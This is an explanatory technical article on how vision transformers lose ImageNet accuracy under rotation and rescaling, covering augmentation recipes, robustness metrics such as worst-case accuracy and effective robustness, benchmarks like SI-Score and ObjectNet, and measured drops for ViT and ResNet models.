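# How vision transformers lose accuracy on rotated and rescaled images, and how much data augmentation recovers

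## What is a vision transformer, and what are rotation and scale shifts?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network for images. It cuts a picture into a grid of small square patches, turns each patch into a vector and relates the vectors to one another by attention, the mechanism at the core of modern language models. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2020, and it has since become the dominant architecture in computer vision. ViTs learn mostly from photographs taken with the camera level and the subject at a comfortable distance. When such a photograph is turned on its side, or its subject is much smaller than usual, a ViT is more likely to misclassify it. The common remedy is to train on rotated and rescaled copies of the pictures. Rotation and rescaling can each be done in several ways that affect a ViT differently, so how much this training helps depends partly on which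 are used.

### From pixels to a class

An image of height H and width W contains N = HW/P² square patches of side P. A colour photograph at the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, with patches of 16 by 16, has 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in total. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the steps that follow, and plain ViTs still use them.

Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The patch embedding multiplies this list by a learned matrix E, the same for all patches, to produce a vector called a token. ViT-Base, the smallest of the three original models, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Its tokens also happen to have 768 entries.

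Nothing in a token records where its patch came from. The model therefore adds a positional encoding, a learned vector that belongs to one place in the grid. At the start of training these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout. The network has to learn from its training pictures that place 15 lies directly under place 1. An extra learned vector, the class token, goes in front of the 196 patch tokens and corresponds to no patch at all. With c for the class token, x₁ to x₁₉₆ for the patches and p for the positional encodings, the input to the first layer is

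z₀ = [c; x₁E; x₂E; …; x₁₉₆E] + p.

Every layer then does two things. Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, a normalisation turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the weighted sum of all the values becomes the update for that token. Information from the bottom right corner can thus reach a patch in the top left corner in the very first layer. Next, a small two-layer network (an MLP) processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to their input, and both begin with a rescaling of the token called layer normalisation (LN):

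z′ = Attention(LN(z)) + z, and then z_next = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′.

After the last transformer layer, the model uses only the class token, which a linear layer converts into one score per class. ImageNet, the standard benchmark, has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so the model produces 1,000 scores for each image. Its prediction is the class with the highest score, and top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which that prediction is correct.

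A convolutional network, such as ResNet, slides the same small filters over the whole picture. Each layer combines a pixel only with its neighbours, and when an object moves a little to the right, the filters' response moves with it. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) shows that convolution has this property for shifts but not for rotations. An ordinary convolutional network therefore learns separate filters for horizontal and vertical lines, as *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) points out. A standard ViT has nothing built in for rotation either, and it has less built-in spatial structure overall. Apart from cutting the image into patches, it must learn nearly all spatial relations from data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, they scored a few percentage points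 below ResNets of similar size. ViTs caught up when trained on 14 to 300 million images.

### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for an image, g for a change such as a quarter turn, gx for the changed image and f for the model. The model is invariant to g if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every image x: the output stays the same. It is equivariant to g if

f(gx) = g f(x).

A model is equivariant to rotation if turning the picture and then running the model gives the same result as running the model and then turning its output. A classifier should usually be invariant instead, meaning its output stays the same when the picture turns, because a turned picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. A model that outlines the dog should be equivariant, since the outline has to turn with the picture.

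The second equation is slightly stricter than the general usage of "equivariance". *Deep Learning for 2D and 3D Rotatable Data* (2019) calls it "same-equivariance" and uses "equivariance" for any case in which each change to the input has a matching change in the output, possibly a different one. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same. The looser definition is more useful for a network's internal features, which are lists of numbers and can't be literally rotated.

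The attention and MLP layers in a ViT are equivariant to permutations of their tokens, but not to rotation or rescaling of the image. Shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way but doesn't otherwise change them. Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, credit part of the architecture's success to permutation equivariance. Positional encoding deliberately breaks it, because otherwise a ViT could not distinguish a photograph from the same photograph with its patches shuffled.

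Equivariance can also be exact or approximate, and a one-pixel change in image width can determine which. Edixhoven and colleagues showed this with convolutional networks whose filters build in quarter turns. They trained a small one to distinguish an image from its rotated copy, which an invariant network cannot do. It failed on a 33 by 33 pixel image, as it should, but succeeded perfectly on a 32 by 32 one. The filters were 3 pixels wide and moved 2 pixels at a time, so they landed on matching positions before and after the turn only on the 33-pixel image. In general, for the positions to match, the input width minus the filter width must be a multiple of the step.

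Invariance alone is no guarantee of quality. A model that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly invariant to rotation.

### Rotation

Experiments on rotation fall into three groups. Some turn every test image by the same angle, then repeat the test at other angles to get a curve. Others draw a new angle for each image from a range, as PyTorch's widely used *RandomRotation* does. The manual page for the R version, R Documentation's *Rotate the image by angle*, gives the usual convention, in which a single number d means a range from −d to +d degrees. A range of ±30° is a mild test, since the average tilt is only 15°, whereas ±180° covers every orientation. The third group uses only multiples of 90°. For example, Nordström and colleagues applied random quarter turns to ImageNet's validation images.

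Unlike most rotations, a quarter turn maps a square grid of pixels exactly onto itself. In an image n pixels wide, the pixel at (x, y) moves to (y, n − 1 − x), which is also a whole-number position, so no interpolation is needed. *Rotation Equivariance and Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) calls the operation "merely a change of indices". In a ViT, the patches change places and their contents rotate, but every pixel value stays the same.

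A 30° rotation moves the pixel one step to the right of the centre to a point 0.87 steps across and half a step up or down, where the grid has no pixel. The software therefore has to estimate the new grid's values from the old pixels. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, which leaves jagged edges, while bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels, which blurs the image slightly.

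Then there are the corners. A tilted square does not fit into an upright frame of the same size, so parts of the picture stick out and parts of the frame stay empty. PyTorch by default keeps the original frame, cuts off what sticks out and fills the gaps with black. For an angle θ between 0° and 90°, the empty share of the frame is

sin θ cos θ / ((1 + sin θ)(1 + cos θ)),

which comes to about 7% at 10°, 15% at 30° and 17% at 45°. An equal share of the original picture disappears.

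A naive test at 45° therefore measures the combined effect of the rotation, the black triangles, the lost content and the interpolation. Edixhoven and colleagues found that the black corners hurt their convolutional networks in addition to the rotation itself. They blacked out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, in both training and testing, so that upright and rotated images have the same outline. This removes about a fifth of the area. They also switched to bilinear interpolation, because the nearest-neighbour method affected accuracy too. Nearest neighbour is the default in PyTorch, so an experiment that keeps the default may overstate the effect of rotation.

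The changes described so far apply to the whole picture, but one can also turn only the object. In *SI-Score*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto backgrounds without other prominent objects, and rotated the object in steps of 20° while the background stayed upright. This avoids black corners but makes the pictures somewhat artificial.

### Scale

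"Scale" is the more slippery word. At least four different operations go by that name:

- **Zoom-in** enlarges the whole picture and keeps the central part that fits the canvas. The object grows and its surroundings fall off the edge.
- **Zoom-out** shrinks the whole picture on the same canvas, and something, usually a plain colour, has to fill the border.
- **An object-size shift** changes how much of the picture the object fills and leaves the background alone. Yung and colleagues pasted upright objects in the centre at every size from 1% to 100% of the image area. In a 224 by 224 input, an object at 1% has the area of about two patches.
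- **A resolution change** supplies the same picture with more or fewer pixels. The patches keep their size, so their number changes.

Suppose a square object 112 pixels wide is centered in a 224 by 224 pixel image, which is divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

| Change | Object's width in pixels | Object's share of the input | Object's area in patches | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 25% | 49 of 196 | as photographed |
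| Zoom-in by a factor of 2 | 224 | 100% | 196 of 196 | gone |
| Zoom-out by a factor of 2 | 56 | 6% | 12 of 196 | shrunken, with an empty border |
| Object-size shift to 5% of the area | 50 | 5% | 10 of 196 | unchanged |
| Resolution change to 448 by 448 | 224 | 25% | 196 of 784 | enlarged with the object |

Zooming in and raising the resolution make the object equally large in pixels, so each patch shows the same fraction of it. But at the higher resolution the model receives four times as many tokens, and it has learned positional encodings for only 196 positions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that the old encodings may lose their meaning here, so they interpolate the 14 by 14 grid of encodings to fit the larger grid. A drop in accuracy after a resolution change can therefore come from the interpolated encodings as well as from the object's size.

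*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) tests scale and resolution separately. Its scale test resizes the image by a factor and takes a central crop, while its resolution test changes the input size and interpolates the positional encodings. Not every study separates the two, so a figure for "robustness to scale" is hard to interpret without knowing which operation produced it.

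### Data augmentation and the default recipe

Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images while keeping their labels. A photograph of a zebra may be mirrored in one pass over the data and cropped in the next, but it is still labelled "zebra". This makes it harder for the network to memorise the training set and pushes it towards invariance to the kinds of alteration used.

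Nearly all training on ImageNet uses two alterations, the left-right flip and the random resized crop. The crop cuts out a region of random size and shape and resizes it to the input size, so objects appear larger or smaller from one pass to the next. *DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) compares its training recipe with four earlier ones, three for ViTs and one for a ResNet, and all five use both alterations when training on ImageNet.

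DeiT III does not add rotations to its training images. Its policy, 3-Augment, applies one of three operations to each image: conversion to grey, solarisation (which distorts the colours) or a Gaussian blur. DeiT III also uses a mild random colour change and two methods that mix pairs of images. *TextTeacher* (2026) still uses 3-Augment to train its standard ViTs at 224 by 224 pixels.

Older recipes include a little rotation. The original DeiT recipe of 2021 relies on RandAugment, which applies operations drawn at random from a fixed list. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (2025) reuses that list of 14 operations, which includes rotation by up to 30° in either direction. A ViT from such a recipe has trained on some tilted images but no sideways or upside-down ones. So "trained with standard augmentation" usually means that the training images varied a good deal in size and at most modestly in angle.

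Training recipes differ even in how much they vary the size of objects. Random resized crops can leave out the labelled object, and Touvron and colleagues show crops from a photograph of a train that contain no train. On ImageNet these crops still help overall, and a small ViT loses 0.9 points of top-1 accuracy without them. For pre-training on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times as large, the same team found a gentler crop more effective. It covers most of the picture and preserves its proportions, so objects vary less in size.

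### When orientation carries meaning

Whether a model should be invariant to rotation depends on the images. The orientation of a tissue sample under a microscope is arbitrary, so the diagnosis should not change when the slide is rotated. White blood cells also have no natural "up". Rotation-equivariant networks are commonly applied to satellite images as well.

Rotating a handwritten digit can change its correct label. A 6 turned by 180° looks like a 9, so a classifier that is exactly invariant to half turns has to give both the same label. Augmentation with half turns would add near-identical shapes with contradictory labels to the training set. Tilts of up to 30° don't cause this problem, and a sensible range of rotations for digits stops well short of 180°.

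Everyday photographs lie somewhere in between. An upside-down car is still a car, but when nearly all the cars in a collection are upright, orientation is a useful clue. Nordström and colleagues suggest that this is why their networks typically did better on ImageNet when the later layers were free to treat orientations differently. Full invariance would remove a clue that works on nearly every picture in the benchmark, so a fully invariant model can lose some accuracy on upright images.

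## How is a robustness gap measured?

The simplest way to measure how much rotation or rescaling hurts a model is to subtract its score on altered images from its score on the upright originals. Most studies start this way, but some then average over many angles, some take the worst angle, some divide by another model's errors, and some ignore the labels altogether. On rotations from the same range, one convolutional network loses 8 points by one of these measures and 31 by another.

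### Accuracy drop and retained accuracy

Call a model's top-1 accuracy on the unchanged images A and its accuracy on the transformed ones A_T. Then

accuracy drop = A − A_T, and retained accuracy = A_T / A.

A model that scores 80% on upright images and 60% on rotated ones drops 20 points and retains 75% of its accuracy. A model that falls from 40% to 30% also retains 75% and drops only 10 points, but it is far less useful.

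Neither figure is enough to choose between models. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. They call the model with the 5-point drop more robust, which seems right, but the model with the 14-point drop is more accurate on both test sets.

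A robustness gap can also shrink because the model got worse. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on photographs and on artistic pictures of the same 200 classes. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images with small pixel changes designed to fool it, cut the gap in error rate from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but errors rose from 7.9% to 25.1% on the photographs and from 63.9% to 68.6% on the art.

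Small drops in accuracy may be sampling noise. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) give a 95% confidence interval of about ±1 percentage point for accuracy measured on 10,000 images. For the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, the interval is about ±0.4 points.

### One angle, the average or the worst case

"Accuracy under 30° rotation" can mean at least three things:

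- **Fixed angle:** the share of images that the model gets right when every image has a tilt of exactly 30°.
- **Average:** the share it gets right when each image has a random tilt between −30° and +30°.
- **Worst case:** the share it gets right at every angle in that range. A single failure counts against the image.

The worst-case accuracy is the probability that f(gx) = y for all g in G, where f is the classifier, x is an image, y is its correct label, and G is the set of allowed transformations.

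It is impossible to test every angle, so Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, approximated the worst case in two ways. Their grid search tests 775 versions of each image, combining 31 angles spaced 2° apart with five horizontal and five vertical shifts. Worst-of-k, which takes less computation, draws k random transformations for each image and keeps the one on which the model does worst. With k = 1, this is the same as the random test, as *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) points out. The same paper calls the result of the grid search "grid accuracy" and reports that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered it only slightly.

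Worst-case accuracy depends considerably on k, the number of random transformations tried on each image. Engstrom and colleagues measured 47.8% accuracy for a ResNet-50 under the worst of 10 random rotations and shifts, and 31.4% under the full grid. Adding attempts can lower the score but not raise it, so a worst-case figure should be reported with its k or its grid.

With rotations alone, the same ResNet-50 scored as follows:

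| Test | Top-1 accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 76.0% | – |
| Random angle within ±30° | 67.9% | 8.1 points |
| Worst of 31 angles within ±30° | 45.0% | 31.0 points |

An image that the network misclassifies at 3 of the 31 angles counts as about a tenth of an error in average accuracy and a full error in worst-case accuracy. The difference between the two figures depends on how the failures are spread across images and angles. If the same images failed at every angle, worst-case accuracy would equal the average, 67.9%. If failures were independent from one angle to the next, it would be 0.679 to the power of 31, or fewer than one image in 100,000. The measured worst-case accuracy of 45% means that some images fail at nearly every angle and others only at scattered angles. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the failures of individual images and found that the angles at which the network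 fails do not form one continuous range, so it can misclassify an image at a small tilt and classify it correctly at a larger one.

The difference between the accuracy loss at a fixed angle and the average loss over a range depends on how the loss grows with the angle. If the loss at tilt θ is c·|θ|^p, the average loss over ±30° is the loss at 30° divided by p + 1. The average is therefore half the loss at 30° if the loss grows linearly (p = 1), and a third if it grows with the square of the angle (p = 2).

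A recent ViT loses accuracy almost in a straight line as the rotation angle grows. In *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested a ViT-B/16 (the Base model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels) on ImageNet. It scored 81.7% on upright images, and with random angles it averaged 79.0% within ±15°, 77.3% within ±30° and 74.8% within ±45°. The paper gives no figure for exactly 30°, but the averages allow a fairly close estimate. Half of all angles within ±30° also lie within ±15°, so the mean accuracy for tilts between 15° and 30° must be 2 × 77.3 − 79.0, or about 75.6%. The same reasoning gives about 70% for tilts between 30° and 45°. At exactly 30°, where the two ranges meet, the model should therefore score around 73%, a loss of roughly 9 points, which is about twice its average loss of 4.4 points over ±30°.

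"4 points at ±30°" and "9 points at 30°" can describe the same ViT. If a study reports several ranges, one figure can be roughly converted to the other. Neither can be converted to the worst case without the predictions for each image.

### Corruption error and flip probability

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced two further measures alongside the benchmarks ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. Both measures use AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, as a baseline.

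ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, to the validation images at five strengths each. Write E(s, c) for a model's error rate under corruption c at strength s. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] of the model / [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] of AlexNet,

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. The division is there because some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise but only 56.5% under changed brightness. As a side effect, one more point of error adds 1.8 points to the corruption error for brightness and 1.1 to that for impulse noise.

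More seriously, mCE mixes robustness with plain accuracy. A ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% is well below AlexNet's, but its error on clean images is also much lower, 23.9% against 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version that subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. On that measure the ResNet-50 scores 105.0%, so it loses slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does. The same formulas would work for rotation, with five angles in place of the five corruption strengths.

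ImageNet-P measures stability instead of accuracy. Each validation image becomes a short film of more than 30 frames in which it gradually turns, grows, slides or changes in some other way. For m films of n frames each, the flip probability is

FP = (number of neighbouring frames with different predictions) / (m(n − 1)).

A network's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, has a flip probability of 15.6% on the scale sequences. Over 30 steps, its prediction changes nearly five times on average, even though the object's size changes only slightly from frame to frame.

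Flip probability is computed without labels. A model that gives the same wrong answer on every frame has a flip probability of zero, and a model that switches from the right answer to a wrong one at the second frame and keeps it has made one flip in 30. Models can also rank differently on stability and accuracy. VGG-11, an older convolutional network, makes slightly more errors on clean images than ResNet-18 (31.0% against 30.2%), but its flip rate is lower for both rotation (64% against 66%) and scale (59% against 66%).

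### Effective robustness

More accurate models tend to do better on altered images too. A new model may therefore gain several points on rotated images without any special resistance to rotation. Taori and colleagues separate the two effects by first fitting a curve β through many ordinary models. For each accuracy on the standard test set, β gives the accuracy to expect on the altered one. Effective robustness is what a model achieves beyond that:

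ρ = A_T − β(A).

Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet's classes and found that a model's accuracy on the new set is about 1.11 times its accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points. This formula serves as a baseline, and a model's effective robustness is the number of points by which it exceeds the predicted accuracy. A model with 80% on the old set should reach 68.6% on the new one, so if it reaches 70.6%, its effective robustness is 2 points. The convolutional network ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old set and 67.0% on the new one. That is 0.3 points above the predicted 66.7%, so it has practically no effective robustness, although its drop of 11.3 points is smaller than that of most weaker models.

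High effective robustness is no use if accuracy falls everywhere. When Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on neighbouring frames from one set of videos, the networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them scored 8.5 points lower on the hard frames than they did without adversarial training. The team therefore also reports relative robustness, which is A_T with the remedy minus A_T without it, and asks that both measures be positive.

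A baseline for rotation and scale is hard to establish because it requires testing dozens of models without robustness interventions under exactly the same transformation. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to 78 standard models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, and warn that for other kinds of change the baseline may depend on the architecture. A line fitted to convolutional networks may therefore be wrong for a ViT. Yung and colleagues use a simpler substitute, comparing ViTs with convolutional networks of similar ImageNet accuracy.

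### Combined accuracy and invariance error

Rahman and colleagues put upright and rotated performance into one number, the geometric mean:

combined accuracy = √(A · A_T).

Their ViT-B/16 has a combined accuracy of 79.4%, the geometric mean of 81.7% on upright images and 77.3% on images rotated within ±30°. The geometric mean is much lower than the ordinary average only when the two accuracies are far apart. For 80% and 60% it is 69.3%, against an average of 70%, while for 90% and 10% it is 30%, against an average of 50%. It also gives both test sets equal weight. This is reasonable for microscope slides, but for a photo app in which one picture in a hundred is sideways, it overstates the value of a remedy that lowers upright accuracy.

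The team's other measure, the invariance error, compares the model's full list of class probabilities before and after the rotation. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

invariance error = average of KL[F(x) ‖ F(gx)], where KL[p ‖ q] = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

F(x) is the set of class probabilities for the upright image, and F(gx) is the set for the rotated one. The sum runs over all classes, and the average is over images and angles. Unlike accuracy, the invariance error captures a loss of confidence that leaves the prediction unchanged. If a model with two classes goes from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, its answer stays the same but the KL divergence is 0.23. The error can also be tiny when the prediction does change. A move from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51% gives a divergence below 0.001.

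Like the flip probability, it ignores the labels. Rahman and colleagues' own comparison has a good example of the consequences. They put a second network in front of the ViT to estimate each picture's rotation and turn it upright. This cut the invariance error by more than half, but accuracy fell from 81.7% to 76.5% on upright images and from 77.3% to 75.8% on rotated ones. The combined system was more consistent and worse at its job. (The local equivariance error, a relative of this measure, looks at vanishingly small transformations and helps to trace a loss to particular layers.)

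### The share of the gap closed

Judging a remedy such as data augmentation takes four accuracies: A and A_T for the untreated model, and A′ and A′_T for the treated one. The share of the gap closed is

share = (A′_T − A_T) / (A − A_T).

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Model | Upright | Rotated | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| With augmentation | 78 | 75 | 3 |

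Augmentation adds 15 points on rotated images, and the original drop was 20, so the share closed is 15/20 = 75%. The upright cost is 2 points and the remaining gap is 3. These always add up to the original drop:

20 = 15 (gained) + 2 (upright cost) + 3 (remaining gap).

Comparing only the two drops, 20 and 3, would suggest that augmentation had removed 85% of the problem, but 10 of those 85 percentage points come from the fall in the upright score.

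With real networks the difference can be much larger. Engstrom and colleagues also trained their ResNet-50 on randomly rotated and shifted images. Its accuracy at random angles within ±30° rose from 67.9% to 69.3%, but its upright accuracy fell from 76.0% to 66.0%. The drop went from 8.1 points to minus 3.3, mostly because upright accuracy fell. The share of the gap closed was only 17%, since rotated accuracy rose by 1.4 points against an original drop of 8.1. On the worst of the 31 angles, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 47.3%, and the share was 7%. The share, like the drop, therefore depends on whether average or worst-case accuracy is used.

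The share is also unreliable when the original drop is small. An error of 0.4 points in the treated model's rotated score shifts the share by 2 percentage points if the untreated model lost 20 points, but by 40 if it lost one. The formula uses the untreated model's upright accuracy as the target, which is fair for quarter turns because they lose no information. But a strong zoom-out leaves some objects only a few pixels wide, so a share of 100% may be impossible for any model.

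### Which benchmarks test rotation or scale?

Several well-known test sets with "ImageNet" in their names do not test rotation or scale, so a high score on them is not evidence of robustness to either.

| Test set | Rotation | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed validation set | Yes, of the whole picture | Yes, by zoom or resolution |
| ImageNet-C | No | No |
| ImageNet-P | Yes, in small steps | Yes, in small steps |
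| ImageNet-V2 | No | No |
| ImageNet-R | No | No |
| ObjectNet | Yes, of the object in three dimensions | No |
| SI-Score | Yes, of the object in the picture plane | Yes, of the object |

**Transformed validation sets** are the most common choice. Researchers rotate or resize ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and keep the labels. The advantage is that, besides the angle or size, only the corners and the interpolation change, but everyone makes their own set, with their own angles, fill colour and software.

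**ImageNet-C** doesn't test whether a model can handle objects at a new size or orientation. Its closest corruptions are zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards the object, and the elastic transformation, which stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture. The set isn't suitable for testing higher resolutions either. Its images are 224 by 224 pixels, and enlarging them adds no information, as *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) notes.

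**ImageNet-V2** is a set of 10,000 new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They didn't deliberately rotate or rescale any images, but the models of the time, nearly all convolutional, still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that attributes most of this drop to a statistical bias in how the team selected the photographs and puts the corrected drop at 3.6 points.

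The R in **ImageNet-R** stands for "renditions", not "rotation". The benchmark contains 30,000 images of paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Accuracy on it has to be compared with accuracy on photographs of the same 200 classes, which are much easier to classify than the full thousand. A ResNet-50 gets 7.9% of those photographs wrong, against 23.9% on the whole validation set. The paper that introduced ImageNet-R also introduced DeepFashion Remixed, a less familiar benchmark that does test scale. It trains models on medium-sized clothes without zoom, then tests them on smaller, larger and zoomed-in ones. But it has its own training set and task, so its results do not carry over to ImageNet classifiers.

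**ObjectNet** (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to real life. Thousands of paid workers photographed household objects in their own homes. A phone animation showed each worker how to place the object in one of 50 orientations, which they matched to within about 20°. The dataset has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. On those 113, convolutional networks did 40–45% worse than on ImageNet. The team also varied the room and camera viewpoint at random, so the drop reflects all of these changes, not just rotation. Laying a chair on its back also shows the camera different surfaces, which rotating a flat picture cannot do.

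Researchers still disagree about how well tests on artificially altered images predict performance on real photographs. Taori and colleagues compared 204 models and found that robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree, since some kinds of augmentation helped their networks on real art and naturally blurry photographs. Djolonga and colleagues evaluated 39 models on 23 robustness measures and found that the measures derived from ImageNet images added very little to plain ImageNet accuracy for distinguishing families of models. None of these studies was mainly about rotation or ViTs, but a good score on artificially tilted validation images doesn't prove that a model can handle photographs taken at an angle.

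### SI-Score

Djolonga and colleagues created SI-Score to vary one property of an object at a time, and Yung and colleagues later used it to compare ViTs with convolutional networks. SI-Score is the only one of these sets that varies both an object's orientation and its size while keeping the background the same.

The objects come from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs with hand-checked outlines. The team kept objects whose class also exists in ImageNet and removed any that were partly hidden, cut off or badly labelled. This left 614 objects from 62 classes. They chose 867 nature photographs as backgrounds and paired each object with two of them, making 1,228 pairs.

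For the rotation set, they pasted each object into the centre at four sizes (20%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the image) and 18 angles, from 1° to 341° in steps of 20°. This would give 72 versions of each pair, or 88,416 images. The finished set has 39,540, apparently largely because they dropped every image in which less than 95% of the object was inside the frame. The size set uses 100 object sizes and has 92,884 of the 122,800 possible images. A third set, with 479,184 images, varies the object's position.

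The angles start at 1°, so there is no perfectly upright image and no exact quarter turn; the nearest to a quarter turn are 81° and 101°. This helps because the software has to interpolate the object at every angle, including the one that serves as upright. Under the 95% rule, however, a long object may fit into the frame at one angle and stick out at another, so the averages for different angles may not cover quite the same objects.

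For rotation, both papers divide a model's accuracy at each angle by its best accuracy at any angle. This differs from retained accuracy only in using the best angle instead of the upright one, and it has the same weakness, since a model that gets 40% right at every angle still scores 100%.

The pictures are also unnatural, with sofas floating in front of mountains. Yung and colleagues respond that the cut-outs are real photographs, that each result averages over more than 1,000 combinations of object and background, and that they compare models with one another instead of relying on absolute scores. SI-Score is therefore better for comparing how well two models handle small or tilted objects than for predicting how many points either would lose in practice.

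## How much accuracy is lost when images are rotated?

ViTs lose far more accuracy when images are rotated by 90° than when they are tilted slightly. On ImageNet, a 5° tilt lowers an ordinary ViT's top-1 accuracy by about half a percentage point. ViTs trained on labelled photographs lose around 13 to 17 points at 45° and roughly 17 to 30 points at 90°. How a model is trained seems to affect these losses more than whether it is a ViT or a convolutional network.

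### From 5° to upside down

Maheshwari (2022), in *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations*, measured how much accuracy four off-the-shelf models lost when all 50,000 ImageNet validation images were rotated by 5°, 10°, 25°, 45° or 90°. Two were ViTs, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16 (about 304 million parameters), and two were convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. Each ViT happens to have almost the same accuracy on upright images as one of the ResNets, so the columns below form matched pairs.

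| | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright accuracy | 76.6% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| Drop at 5° (points) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Drop at 10° | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Drop at 25° | 7.5 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Drop at 45° | 16.7 | 15.3 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Drop at 90° | 30.0 | 26.4 | 26.6 | 24.9 |
| Drop when flipped upside down | 29.6 | 24.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 |
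| Retained accuracy at 45° | 78.2% | 79.9% | 83.1% | 84.2% |
| Retained accuracy at 90° | 60.8% | 65.3% | 66.0% | 68.2% |

As the rotation angle increases, accuracy falls slowly at first, then faster, then more slowly again. ViT-B/16 loses 0.13 points per degree over the first 5°, 0.46 between 25° and 45°, and 0.30 between 45° and 90°. From 10° to 45°, its loss grows roughly as the angle to the power of 1.4, somewhat faster than linearly. Rotating the images in the opposite direction changed each model's accuracy by less than half a point at every angle tested in both directions.

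Maheshwari did not rotate images by 180°, but the upside-down flip is a good substitute. A half turn is the same as an upside-down flip followed by a left-right flip, and a left-right flip alone lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by only 0.1 points. A half turn should therefore lower it by about 30 points, no more than a quarter turn does. There are no measurements between 90° and 180°. The loss may well be higher at 135° than at 90° or 180°, because the image is both far from upright and missing its corners.

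When rotating an image by 90° causes ViT-B/16 to misclassify it, the correct class usually falls outside the model's five highest-scoring classes. The top five include the correct class for 93.7% of upright images but only 69.2% of rotated ones. This drop of 24.5 points is nearly as large as the 30-point drop in top-1 accuracy.

### How much of the loss is due to the missing corners?

A 45° rotation also cuts off about 17% of the picture. Maheshwari does not state how the software filled the empty corners. The same paper includes a rough control for the lost content, which blanks out a rectangle 40% as high and 40% as wide as the image (16% of its area) without rotating anything. This lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 6.0 points, compared with 16.7 for the 45° rotation. Losing the corners probably lowers accuracy by less than 6.0 points, since objects in ImageNet tend to sit near the centre,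 where a rectangle can hide them. If so, well over half of the loss at 45° comes from the rotation itself or from interpolation.

A quarter turn has neither of these side effects, yet all four models lose 1.7 to 2.0 times as much accuracy at 90° as at 45°. The loss at 90° is the clearest evidence that these models depend on orientation.

### Quarter turns in newer ViTs

The ViTs in that test are weak by current standards. Nordström and colleagues tested stronger ones, trained with the DeiT III recipe, as baselines for their own modified ViTs, one version of which loses no accuracy under quarter turns. When they applied a random quarter turn to each validation image, ViT-L/16 lost 13.4 points of accuracy and ViT-H/14, which has 632 million parameters and slightly smaller patches, lost 12.6.

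These figures probably understate the loss on sideways and upside-down images. The paper doesn't specify whether the random turns include 0°. If the test chooses among 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° with equal probability, a quarter of the images stay upright and lose nothing, so

average loss = ¾ × loss on the turned images.

The loss on the turned images is then 13.4 × 4/3 = 17.9 points for ViT-L/16 and 12.6 × 4/3 = 16.8 for ViT-H/14.

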